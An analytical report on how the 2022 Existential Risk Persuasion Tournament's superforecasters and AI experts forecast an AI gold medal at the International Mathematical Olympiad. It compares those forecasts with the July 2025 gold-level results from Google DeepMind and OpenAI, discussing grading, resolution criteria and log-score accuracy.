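# Forecasts of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad: the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the July 2025 results

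## What did the tournament's forecasters predict about AI and the Olympiad?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting contest, from June to October 2022. Participants were asked to predict when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-level scores. According to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament's superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate prediction) had given that outcome a 2.3% probability, and its AI experts had given it 8.6%.

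### The Olympiad

The IMO is a yearly contest that dates from 1959. Each country sends six pre-university students, who face six problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025) of Google DeepMind. The students work in two sessions of four and a half hours over two days, with no tools or internet, according to an announcement by Alexander Wei of OpenAI quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

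Each of the six problems requires a proof and is worth up to seven points, so a perfect score is 42. A correct final answer without an argument earns little. The top half of contestants receive medals, and about 8% receive gold. The cut-off for gold varies from year to year with the difficulty of the paper. In 2025 it was 35, equal to five complete solutions. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that both AI systems reached it by solving the first five problems, and that both missed the sixth.

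The Olympiad is a good subject for forecasting questions because it happens on a known date, the problems are new each time, and the organisers set the threshold for gold based on how human contestants perform, without input from AI developers.

### The tournament

The tournament had 169 participants, by FRI's count. The superforecasters among them had earned the name in the Good Judgment Project, an earlier series of tournaments, as Rose Hadshar explains in a post on AI timelines written with FRI. In the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024), Karger, an economist and a research director at FRI, gave examples of questions they had forecast well, such as who would win a foreign election, what the price of gold would be, and whether a country would see protests. These questions looked ahead up to about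 two years. The Olympiad result came a little under three years after the tournament closed, somewhat beyond the range over which anyone had shown the superforecasters to be accurate.

The experts were people who published or worked on artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons, biological risks and similar subjects. FRI's analysts sorted applicants by publication record and work history. The number of experts is unclear. Hadshar's post lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while another FRI post on the same tournament lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The discrepancy matters little for the Olympiad forecasts, since only a fraction of either group answered any one AI question.

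The experts' 8.6% is not an estimate of what AI researchers in general believed in 2022, because the experts who stayed to the end were a self-selected group. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken an interest in advanced AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Any bias from this selection was probably upwards, since people who join a tournament on existential risk are more likely than most to expect fast progress in AI.

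Participants forecast in four stages. They first worked alone, without seeing anyone else's forecasts. FRI then put superforecasters and experts on separate teams. The expert teams mixed fields, so an AI researcher might spend weeks arguing with specialists in nuclear weapons. In the third stage, FRI merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts worked together. In the fourth, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again. Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, and by Karger's estimate they produced more than five million words.

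Every participant had to answer the questions about existential risk, which were the main point of the tournament. The Olympiad question was one of 45 shorter-run questions. Each participant received a random selection of these and could answer more, and some answered all 45.

The organisers had offered recruits between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Accuracy on questions about 2100 cannot be scored until then, so FRI also tried bonuses for writing rationales that persuaded others and for correctly predicting other participants' answers, both of which it could measure immediately. On a question likely to resolve within a decade or so, the second bonus may have given forecasters with unusual views about AI some reason to consider the consensus. The published results show no sign that this affected the Olympiad forecasts, but the design did not rule it out.

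*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that after four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's forecasts much on the large questions of risk. FRI could not compare initial and final forecasts on the 45 shorter-run questions because too few people had entered an early forecast, which Karger called a flaw of the project. The Olympiad figures are therefore final forecasts, and it is unknown whether the superforecasters started above or below 2.3%.

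Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November and made language models a common topic of conversation. By then, participants had seen GPT-3 and the first good image generators and had heard rumours of GPT-4.

### From a year to a probability

According to FRI's summary, participants forecast the year when AI "will win a gold medal" at the Olympiad. The summary omits the resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide how a question is settled, so it does not specify whether the AI has to enter the contest officially, who has to mark its work, or whether it must keep to the students' time limits.

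The question asks for a year, so a percentage for 2025 has to be calculated from the forecasters' answers. On another of the tournament's date questions, about the arrival of an advanced AI system, forecasters each gave the years by which they thought the event had a 5%, 50% (the median) and 95% chance of having happened. If a forecaster did the same for the Olympiad and answered 2024, 2030 and 2050, the probability would rise from 5% at the end of 2024 to 50% at the end of 2030. If those 45 percentage points were spread evenly over the six years, the probability would rise by 7.5 points a year, and the chance of a gold medal by the end of 2025 would be 5 + 7.5 = 12.5%.

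The median alone does not determine the probability for 2025. If the same forecaster kept 2030 as the median but moved the earliest year from 2024 to 2025, the probability for 2025 would drop from 12.5% to 5%. The probability also may not rise evenly between those years. Someone who expects a breakthrough late in the decade would give 2025 a lower probability than the straight line does.

A second, more sceptical forecaster answers 2027, 2035 and 2070. Because 2025 is earlier than all three years, this forecaster's probability for 2025 is below 5%, but a more exact number requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. The superforecasters' 2.3% is also below 5%. If FRI collected the Olympiad forecasts in the same three-point form, the decimal place depends partly on a curve that an analyst chose, and the safe reading is "well under 5%". FRI's summary does not describe the method it used.

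FRI reports the probability that each group gave to the "outcome", but doesn't specify whether this means a first gold *by* 2025 or *in* 2025. The probability of a first gold by 2025 is larger because it includes 2023 and 2024 (in the first example, 12.5% against 7.5%). The natural reading is "by 2025", which is also more generous to the forecasters.

### The forecasts

| Group | Probability given to the July 2025 outcome | Median year for an AI gold medal, as usually reported |
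|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | about 2035 |
| Domain experts (AI) | 8.6% | about 2030 |

The percentages come from FRI. The median years are those usually given with them in accounts of the tournament. These years are best treated as approximate, because FRI's summary shows them only in a chart.

The superforecasters gave the outcome about a 1-in-43 chance and the experts about 1 in 12, nearly four times as high. Still, both groups thought it very unlikely to happen so soon, and the gap between them in percentage points is small. The difference is also consistent with their answers elsewhere. The median date for an advanced AI system, one that could among other things hold up in a two-hour adversarial Turing test, was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among domain experts. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published ten months before the Olympiad result, Karger thought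 the two groups were rather close on what AI would be able to do but disagreed about its economic effects and its dangers.

The medians also show that both groups thought a machine could win gold, but they got the timing wrong. An expert with a median of 2030 thought an AI gold medal was as likely as not within eight years of the forecast, and the superforecasters' median of 2035 was only thirteen years away.

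The domain experts' median of 8.6% may rest on only a few forecasts. FRI's summary gives no head count for the Olympiad question, but Hadshar gives counts for other AI questions. Nine domain experts and 32 to 34 superforecasters answered the one about advanced AI, and only five domain experts answered another about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. If the Olympiad question drew similar numbers, the experts' median is fragile, because one participant's change of mind could shift it noticeably. The tournament's pandemic forecasts also came from a small group of experts. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) used forecasts from 14 biosecurity experts and treated the changes in those forecasts over time as weak evidence. The superforecasters' Olympiad figure is probably more reliable, since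 they outnumbered the experts several times over on the AI questions for which Hadshar gives counts.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published the Olympiad figures in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. FRI highlights four questions about AI benchmarks, and both groups gave the actual outcome a lower probability on the Olympiad question than on the other three.

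### The reasons they gave

The teams' written rationales are the best evidence of what participants thought at the time. The rationales that Hadshar and FRI have excerpted come from questions about general AI and AI catastrophe and do not discuss olympiad mathematics. But they show how the forecasters viewed AI progress in 2022, which anyone estimating a date for a gold medal would have had to form a view on.

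One team said its members were divided. Some projected from the past year or two, when language models had improved very fast, and so expected short timelines. Others took what the team called the long view, noting that the idea of AI had been around for some 75 years and that many optimistic predictions had failed in that time. Both approaches are reasonable. The long view relies on a base rate, which works well for superforecasters in geopolitics, where elections and coups have plenty of precedents. But a base rate drawn from 75 years of mostly unsuccessful methods is weak evidence about a method that has only recently begun to work.

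Participants who expected fast progress also cited evidence beyond the trend. Several teams observed that machine learning had often reached milestones sooner than experts expected. One noted that forecasts for a weak form of general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had moved six years earlier during 2022. Another cited the scaling hypothesis, the claim that larger models with more data and computing power would be enough, without new theoretical ideas.

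Sceptics, however, held that deep learning had limits that more computing power would not remove. One team's rationale included the view that current research was "a dead end for AGI", and others thought that a fundamental breakthrough would have to come first. Karger recalls that the less worried participants expected the returns to scale to slow down, perhaps because of regulation or restrictions on data. This disagreement was also central to the Olympiad forecast, because someone who thinks that language models only imitate the surface of text will not expect one to produce five complete proofs three years later, while accepting the scaling hypothesis leaves no particular reason to rule that out.

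One team gave low forecasts but wrote that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and expected AI to matter a great deal, later published an account of the discussions. He wrote that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was "the same kind of hype" that had led to earlier disappointments, and that he could not get them to look closely enough to see why this time might differ. This is one side's description of the other, but the forecasters' rationales support it. A participant from the sceptical camp complained that most of those worried about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning and had not dealt with the serious objections.

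Both thought the format was poor at finding the source of a disagreement. McCluskey counted 59 questions and felt that the persuasion was spread too thinly across them, with participants asked to focus on at least 15 each and encouraged to look at more. McCluskey also thought that discussion reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks and then went on for nearly three months. Another participant, commenting under FRI's announcement, remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and then often waiting more than a week for a response, by which time they had forgotten the details. Under those conditions, probably nobody spent many hours on the question about a mathematics contest, which was one of 45 on the shorter-run list.

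## What did the AI systems achieve in July 2025, and does it answer the question?

Contestants sat the 2025 Olympiad on 15 and 16 July on Australia's Sunshine Coast. No AI system had reached a gold-equivalent score by then, according to *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, a preview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. OpenAI announced a gold-equivalent score on 19 July, and Google DeepMind announced one on 21 July. Each company's system solved every problem but the sixth and scored 35 points, exactly the cut-off for gold.

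| | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Advanced version of Gemini Deep Think | Unnamed experimental language model |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Score | 28 (silver) | 35 (gold) | 35 (gold) |
| Form of the proofs | Formal languages such as Lean | Ordinary mathematical prose | Ordinary mathematical prose |
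| Time | Two to three days | The students' time limit | The students' time limit |

The conditions changed between 2024 and 2025, as well as the score. In 2024, as Luong and Lockhart explain, human experts first had to translate each problem into a formal language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and then translate the proofs back. The computation took days, whereas students have nine hours in all. That system finished one point below the 2024 gold cut-off of 29. If it had scored one more point, a sceptic could still have said that it took a different and easier exam. Both 2025 systems worked from the official problem statements and wrote their proofs in natural language, so neither needed a translator.

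Gemini Deep Think is a mode in which the model explores several approaches at once and combines them before answering. For the Olympiad, DeepMind trained it further on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). DeepMind also gave it a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added some general tips on how to tackle IMO problems to its instructions.

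OpenAI presented its model as less specialised. Alexander Wei, who led the work, credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation when answering. His colleague Noam Brown said that it was not an IMO-specific model, though the team had collected and trained on high-quality mathematical data. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes both. The advance they described was in applying reinforcement learning to answers that are hard to mark. The method works most easily when a program can mark each answer right or wrong, as it can in a contest with whole-number answers, but a proof several pages long can take an expert hours to grade. Brown said the new model thought for hours, while OpenAI's earlier o1 thought for seconds. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with the team, reports that the work took three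 people two months.

Neither announcement gives the amount of computing power, or the number of attempts the system made at a problem before settling on an answer.

### Who checked the proofs

Coordinators mark students' scripts at the Olympiad. Evan Chen, a coordinator in 2024 and 2025, describes the process in his blog post *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025). The coordinators for each problem write a marking scheme before they see any scripts, then read the scripts and meet each national team's leader to agree on a score.

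According to Luong and Lockhart, IMO coordinators graded Google's solutions by the same criteria as the students'. Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, confirmed Google's score of 35 points and said the graders had found the solutions clear and precise. OpenAI arranged its own marking. Wei reported, in the thread reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, that three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and finalised a score only when all three agreed.

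OpenAI's graders did not have the official marking schemes, which are not public. Joseph Myers had argued in June, in a discussion among Lean users (Lean Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), that a score is properly comparable with a human one only if the graders use the same scheme. This matters because a single deducted point would have turned gold into silver. Chen, who marked problem 3, recalls that the scheme was harsh that year and that the problem captain had to assure team leaders in several meetings that it really was that strict. Three medallists could correctly judge all five of OpenAI's proofs valid and still overlook a slip for which a student would have lost a point.

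Some coordinators doubted that any company's grading was official. A volunteer grader who blogs as sragavan99 (2025), in *IMO 2025*, called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a few individual graders is not the same as marking through channels the organisers endorse. Another coordinator, in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, described company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to evaluate scripts on the spot. Neither writer named the company. Dolinar's statement names Google DeepMind and gives its score, so Google's 35 has better support than informal grading at a party would provide. It remains unclear how many coordinators took part and what procedure they followed.

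The companies also disagreed about when to announce results. According to sragavan99, OpenAI posted its result within an hour of the students receiving their medals. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that DeepMind had waited because the IMO board had asked all AI labs to do so. Brown replied that a board member had asked OpenAI only to wait until after the award ceremony, and that OpenAI had done so.

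Both companies published their proofs, so anyone who knows enough mathematics can check them. One commenter under the coordinator's post read both systems' answers to problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected full marks for all of them, although OpenAI's answer to problem 4 went in circles for a long time. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) plays down the result's significance but concludes that both systems solved the five problems without a logical gap. It also notes that a third company, Harmonic, solved the same five with a model that writes formal proofs. The validity of the proofs is therefore not seriously in doubt, and the open questions are about how the systems arrived at them.

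### Tao's objection

Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician who won IMO gold as a student, made the best-known case for caution. He imagined an Olympiad team leader who changes the format. The leader might give the students days instead of hours, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or allow computer algebra and internet searches. The leader might also let the six students work together and steer them towards promising approaches. The leader might submit only the best of six attempts at each problem or, if none was good enough, withdraw the team without reporting the failure.

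In every version, the students write the proofs themselves, but a team that might not always reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold in some versions. Tao concluded that simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and human contestants, are unreliable unless someone other than the competitors controls the test. He also declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed before the contest, and said he was not singling out any one result.

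Models already available to the public in July 2025 give an idea of how much scores can depend on the help a model gets. MathArena, a project that tests such models on new contest problems, had each model write 32 answers to a problem and judge them against each other in a knockout bracket, which according to Epoch AI raised scores significantly. The best of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fully solved one of the six problems when it had four such tries at each. Other researchers then reported that the same model solved five of the six when they built more steps around it. Commenters under the coordinator's post noted that these researchers had given the model hints, such as to try induction on problem 1 and analytic geometry on problem 2.

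Some of Tao's alterations clearly do not apply to the two gold-level systems. Nobody rewrote the problems for them, and both companies reported a 4.5-hour limit. Others apply at least in part. DeepMind gave its model general hints, and the model's parallel thinking resembles several students pooling their work. Unlimited hardware can also fit a great deal of work into 4.5 hours. Tao covered this possibility by imagining a time machine that gives the students months to work while the invigilators' clock runs normally.

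*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* replies that these details matter for ranking models against each other but barely affect the main finding. Almost any high-school student would still nearly always score zero, even with extra time, five teammates and the pick of the best attempt. An AI system that runs many attempts in parallel can also do so outside a contest, so there is little reason to treat this as cheating.

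The reply is mostly right for the tournament's question, which asked forecasters when AI would reach gold. A system that reaches gold counts even if it needs a warehouse of computers. The quiet withdrawals Tao describes would be a serious flaw in a study of how *often* AI systems succeed, but the five proofs are valid even if another lab did not disclose a failure.

The reply is weaker on tools and human help. It treats the absence of outside tools as confirmed, but the companies themselves confirmed it. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, Dolinar said that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the computing power used and whether humans were involved. In a footnote to its announcement, DeepMind similarly says that the IMO reviewed the submitted answers but not the system behind them. Readers can check a published proof, but they can't tell from it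 who or what found the argument. Still, rejecting the result on these grounds would mean supposing that two rival companies both misdescribed their systems in the same week.

### Is a gold-level score the same as winning gold?

No AI system was a contestant in 2025, and all the medals went to students. Davies (2025) wrote for Euronews that Google had "actually entered the competition", but the IMO said in a statement carried in Arab News' *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* that companies had "privately tested closed-source AI models on this year's problems". Outsiders could not rerun the test because OpenAI and DeepMind had not released their models. OpenAI said that it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months, and DeepMind planned to release its model first to a group of trusted testers.

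The Forecasting Research Institute counted the July 2025 results as an AI gold medal. Its summary describes the forecasts as being about the year in which AI "will win a gold medal", but treats "gold-level performance" as the outcome. That phrase is looser, but it is a reasonable reading of the first. The Olympiad is for pre-university students, so under a literal reading no AI could win, and forecasters would have had no reason to name 2030 or 2035. If a gold-equivalent score counts, Google's result is enough to resolve the question without OpenAI's, because the IMO's president confirmed it and the system worked within the students' time limit.

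Other forecasting questions had stricter terms. The best known, Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), requires an open-source system, meaning one whose developers publish it for anyone to run. Neither July 2025 system qualified, and the question stayed open.

The *IMO Grand Challenge*, a proposed set of rules for an AI attempt at gold, also requires openness. Developers would have to release their system publicly before the first day of the Olympiad, and its results would have to be easy to reproduce. The system would have the same 4.5 hours as the students for each set of three problems, with no limit on computing power and no internet access. It would have to write its proofs in Lean, whose checker would have to verify each one within ten minutes, and it would receive no partial credit. Google's and OpenAI's systems kept to the time limit, but the companies had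 not released them publicly beforehand, and their proofs were not in Lean. The rules would address several of Tao's worries, since anyone could rerun a published system and see how often it succeeded. They would also exclude most of the strongest models, because the leading companies seldom publish them.

Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, where people bet real money, required an AI to have "won the gold medal" before 2026. The wording was as simple as the tournament's, but the market listed the IMO Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets, a trading firm, as sources for verifying the result, so traders had to guess whether the open-source condition also applied. When a trader on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* pointed out that real-money markets gave much lower odds, another suggested that those markets were probably about an open-source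 AI. Forecasts of "AI gold" from different sites are therefore not always forecasts of the same event.

A question about solving the hardest problem would have had the opposite answer. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which sets out the terms of a wager between the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, includes a version of the forecast with that target. To avoid disputes, it defines the hardest problem as problem 6. It uses problem 3 instead if problem 6 is geometry, or if problem 3 is combinatorics and problem 6 is algebra. In 2025 problem 3 was number theory and problem 6 was combinatorics, so problem 6 counted as the hardest, and neither system solved it.

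### How close it was

According to Chen, 45 students finished on the same score as the two systems, and anyone a point lower took silver.

The 2025 exam also had an unusual spread of difficulty. An Olympiad usually has two easy problems, two medium ones and two hard ones, with the hard ones as problems 3 and 6. Epoch AI compared years using Chen's difficulty ratings for olympiad problems. In 2025, problems 1 to 5 were rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and problem 6 was rated 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five or more problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems in that time were rated 50 or higher. DeepMind's 2024 system had solved a problem rated 40, higher than any of the five that AI systems solved to earn gold in 2025.

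Only Problem 3 was out of place, because it was easy for its position. It concerns functions f from positive integers to positive integers such that f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a) for every a and b, and it asks for the smallest constant c for which f(n) is never more than cn. The condition holds for all a and b, so a solver can substitute convenient values. Setting b equal to a shows that f(a) must divide a^a. Substituting primes then shows that, unless f(n) = n for every n, every value of f is a power of 2, and the answer, c = 4, follows fairly quickly. Chen normally feels lucky to solve a problem in this position within four and a half hours, but got up at five in the morning to try this one and had a full solution by six.

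Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 by 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and column is left uncovered. The correct answer is 2,112, although the obvious guess is 4,048. No language model found the correct number or proved that it is the minimum.

The systems did not necessarily win gold because problem 3 was easy, since the cut-off depends on how the students do. When many students solve five problems, the cut-off rises to 35 points. With a harder problem 3, the systems might have solved only four problems, for 28 points, but the cut-off would probably have been lower too. Under the 2024 cut-off of 29, a score of 28 would have missed gold by one point.

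Losing that point would have moved the first AI gold medal only a year closer to the forecast dates. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai.

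## How large was the miss, and did others forecast better?

The log score is a standard way to grade a probability forecast. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. With base-2 logarithms, the score is measured in bits. A forecaster who gave the outcome 50% scores 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds 1 bit.

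The superforecasters gave the July 2025 outcome a 2.3% probability, which makes its surprise −log₂(0.023) ≈ 5.4 bits, slightly more than that of a fair coin landing heads five times in a row. The experts gave it 8.6%, or about 3.5 bits. The 1.9-bit gap corresponds to the ratio of the two probabilities, 8.6 / 2.3 ≈ 3.7. Someone who thought beforehand that one of the two groups had the right picture of AI progress, and considered each equally likely, should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1, or about 79%. Someone who had trusted the superforecasters four times as much should now trust the two groups about equally.

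The size of the miss depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score squares the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast scores 0.977² ≈ 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% forecast scores 0.914² ≈ 0.84. Both scores are very poor, and the gap between them is small. The log score is more informative for rare events, because the Brier score is almost the same for a 2% forecast as for a 0.02% forecast.

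One event can't prove bad calibration. When a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives events a 2.3% chance, about one in 43 of them will happen, and the Olympiad result could have been one of those. The Forecasting Research Institute had 38 resolved questions, many of them about unlikely events, so one large surprise among them would not have been strange.

Still, 2.3% was a confident forecast. The 2023, 2024 and 2025 Olympiads were yet to come when the tournament closed. Spread evenly over those three contests, 2.3% is about 0.8% each, or 1 in 130, and the experts' 8.6% is about 3% each.

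### The other three AI questions

The tournament also asked about three benchmarks, which are standard tests that researchers use to compare AI models.

| Question | What it tests | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Contest mathematics problems with short written answers | 9.3% (3.4 bits) | 21.4% (2.2 bits) |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level | 7.2% (3.8 bits) | 25% (2.0 bits) |
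| QuALITY | Multiple-choice questions about passages thousands of words long | 20.1% (2.3 bits) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) |
| Olympiad gold | Full proofs of new contest problems | 2.3% (5.4 bits) | 8.6% (3.5 bits) |
| Average probability | | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On all four questions, AI did better than either group expected, and the experts gave the outcome a higher probability than the other group did. If the questions were independent, the ratios between the two groups' probabilities (2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7) would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI.

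But the questions are not independent. The same larger, better-trained language models raised the scores on all three benchmarks, and their successors scored the Olympiad points. A forecaster who underestimated that development would miss all four questions. The combined evidence is therefore stronger than the factor of 3.7 from the Olympiad alone, but much weaker than a factor of 65.

Some evidence also suggests that forecasters do not generally underestimate AI. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, analysed an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI progress and found no bias in either direction across the questions as a whole, though the forecasts only narrowly beat chance.

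The benchmark percentages are harder to interpret than the Olympiad ones because a benchmark score can fall anywhere between 0 and 100, whereas an AI either reaches a gold-level score or does not. Any sensible forecaster would give a score of exactly 94.8% a probability close to zero, so the figures must refer to a range, such as "this score or higher" or a band around the result. In its summary, FRI says only that forecasters assigned these probabilities "to the achieved outcomes".

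The simplest reading does not quite fit the other available numbers. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reported the tournament's MATH forecasts for 2024. The experts' median was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%, meaning they saw only a 5% chance of a higher score. The Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett 2021) ended at the start of 2025 with a best result of 94.8%. If FRI had used the probability that experts gave to a score of 94.8% or higher, the figure should have been about 5%, but it was 21.4%. FRI may have used an earlier record from 2024, a band of scores, or an average of individual forecasts.

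If 21.4% was the probability given to one band of scores, it might be quite a respectable forecast. Someone who divides the plausible scores into five equal bands and has no idea which is right would give each band 20%, whereas on a yes-or-no question they would give each answer 50%. The averages of 9.7% and 24.6% may therefore mix two different scales. They can show that the experts did better than the superforecasters, since FRI presumably scored both groups in the same way, but they are a poor measure of how wrong either group was in absolute terms.

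### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued about the Olympiad in November 2021, and Christiano wrote up their forecasts in February 2022, eight months before the tournament closed. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. They staked no money. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky would receive "1 bit of epistemic credit" if an AI won gold.

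Christiano's and Yudkowsky's log scores differ by one bit. Because an AI won gold, Christiano's 8% forecast receives a penalty of 3.6 bits and Yudkowsky's 16% forecast receives 2.6. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have scored better by only log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. This asymmetry is fair because both men thought a gold medal unlikely, so observers would have learned little from its absence about which of them understood AI better.

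The bet's original wording was loose in places, and before the 2025 contest Christiano posted detailed terms on a play-money Manifold market about it, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Christiano would concede if a company credibly announced that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had fully solved enough of that year's problems for gold, with 4.5 hours for each day's paper. The AI could write many candidate proofs but had to choose one to submit. Developers could not run a hundred different systems and report the one that won. They could mark the proofs themselves if their conclusion looked defensible, and they did not have to publish the system. A commenter under the original post later reported that the market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming".

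Christiano won the other half of the argument. He had put less than 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years, and the gold-level systems of 2025 did not solve it. In 2024, the outcome depended on the rule for identifying the hardest problem. Google DeepMind's system solved problem 6 that year, but problem 3 counted as the hardest because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. The system did not solve problem 3.

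Christiano's 8% was close to the tournament experts' 8.6% and about three and a half times the superforecasters' 2.3%. The superforecasters had eight more months of evidence than Christiano, including a large jump in AI's mathematical ability that summer. Yudkowsky's 16% was the best of these forecasts, although he gave little analysis to support it.

Some of the people who replied to Christiano gave higher probabilities. One commenter gave 30% and called it just an intuition. Another, who had served on the jury of a similar olympiad, argued that ordinary algebraic software could probably handle most geometry problems, and that mechanical methods also work on some algebra and number theory problems. On an exam like the one in 2015, the commenter wrote, a dedicated AI might score 35 points without making any progress on Problem 6, which was combinatorics. The gold-level systems of 2025 did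 this, although they were general language models rather than dedicated software.

### How later forecasts moved

In November 2021, Metaculus forecasters' median date for an AI winning IMO gold was 2039, and they gave about an 8% chance that an AI would pass the IMO Grand Challenge by 2025. Their median for July 2022 is usually quoted as about 2029. That is slightly earlier than the tournament experts' median of about 2030 and well before the superforecasters' 2035, even though the Metaculus question requires an open-source system, which should push the date later.

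| Date | Metaculus median, open-source AI | Manifold price, any AI by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 2039 | |
| Early 2022 | | 58%, then 40% |
| July 2022 | about 2029 | |
| July 2024 | 2026 | 69% |
| October 2024 | July 2026 | |
| February 2025 | April 2026 | |
| May 2025 | | 82% |
| 12 July 2025 | | 45% |
| After OpenAI's announcement | | 93% |

The Metaculus median was fairly steady once it reached 2026, but some of the forecasts behind it were probably out of date. In February 2025, the lower quartile on Metaculus was 4 February 2025, so a quarter of the probability fell before that date, even though no AI had won by then and the Olympiad takes place in July.

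Manifold prices swung much more. After the early trades in the table, the price fell to a low of roughly 20%. It jumped when DeepMind announced its silver-medal score in July 2024 and later reached 85%. Three days before the contest, it was down to 45%.

Traders had some reason for doubt. Commenters on a second Manifold market, which covered only the 2025 Olympiad, cited results from that spring's USAMO, an American contest in the same format. Leading language models had scored below 5% on its proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored about 25%, and traders argued about whether this was real progress or the model had already seen the problems. One trader reported that real-money markets stood at 30% when Manifold stood at 70%. A play-money price is a rough estimate, particularly on a long-dated question where a trader's stake is locked up for years. But even a 45% forecast receives a penalty of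 only 1.2 bits, far less than the penalty for any of the 2022 forecasts from named people or from the tournament.

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI made the most detailed forecast from just before the contest. He gave AlphaProof, DeepMind's specialised theorem prover, a 70% chance of gold. He expected less from general language models, giving a 60% chance that at least one would solve three problems. He gave only a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or problem 6, or show real creativity.

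Burnham's forecast implied at most a 5% chance of what happened, because a language model could not solve five of the six problems without solving problem 3 or problem 6. He therefore lost at least 4.3 bits, more than the tournament experts lost three years earlier on the broader question. He was somewhat unlucky, since problem 3 was unusually easy for its position. He was right to think gold likely, but he expected it from a formal prover such as AlphaProof. DeepMind entered a language model instead, so the results did not directly test his 70% forecast, although Harmonic's five solutions did come from a formal prover.

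Other recent forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared median forecasts for 2025 with the results on five benchmarks. The forecasts were about right on tests of AI research engineering and advanced mathematics, fairly close on software repair and computer use, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. They covered a much shorter period than the tournament's, and the forecasters already knew how fast AI was improving.

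### What forecasters could have known in 2022

The best warning at the time came from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned in August 2021. Paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best AI scores on several benchmarks for the following four summers. For MATH, they expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022. The actual best score was 50.3%, achieved by Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. The previous record was about 7%.

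Tournament participants could read about this result while they were still forecasting, and at least one did, calling it "a warning to not underestimate future progress" in a written rationale that Steinhardt quotes. In the tournament's first stage, however, superforecasters put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, barely above what Minerva had already achieved. They later raised it, but the early number suggests that some of them were not following the field closely.

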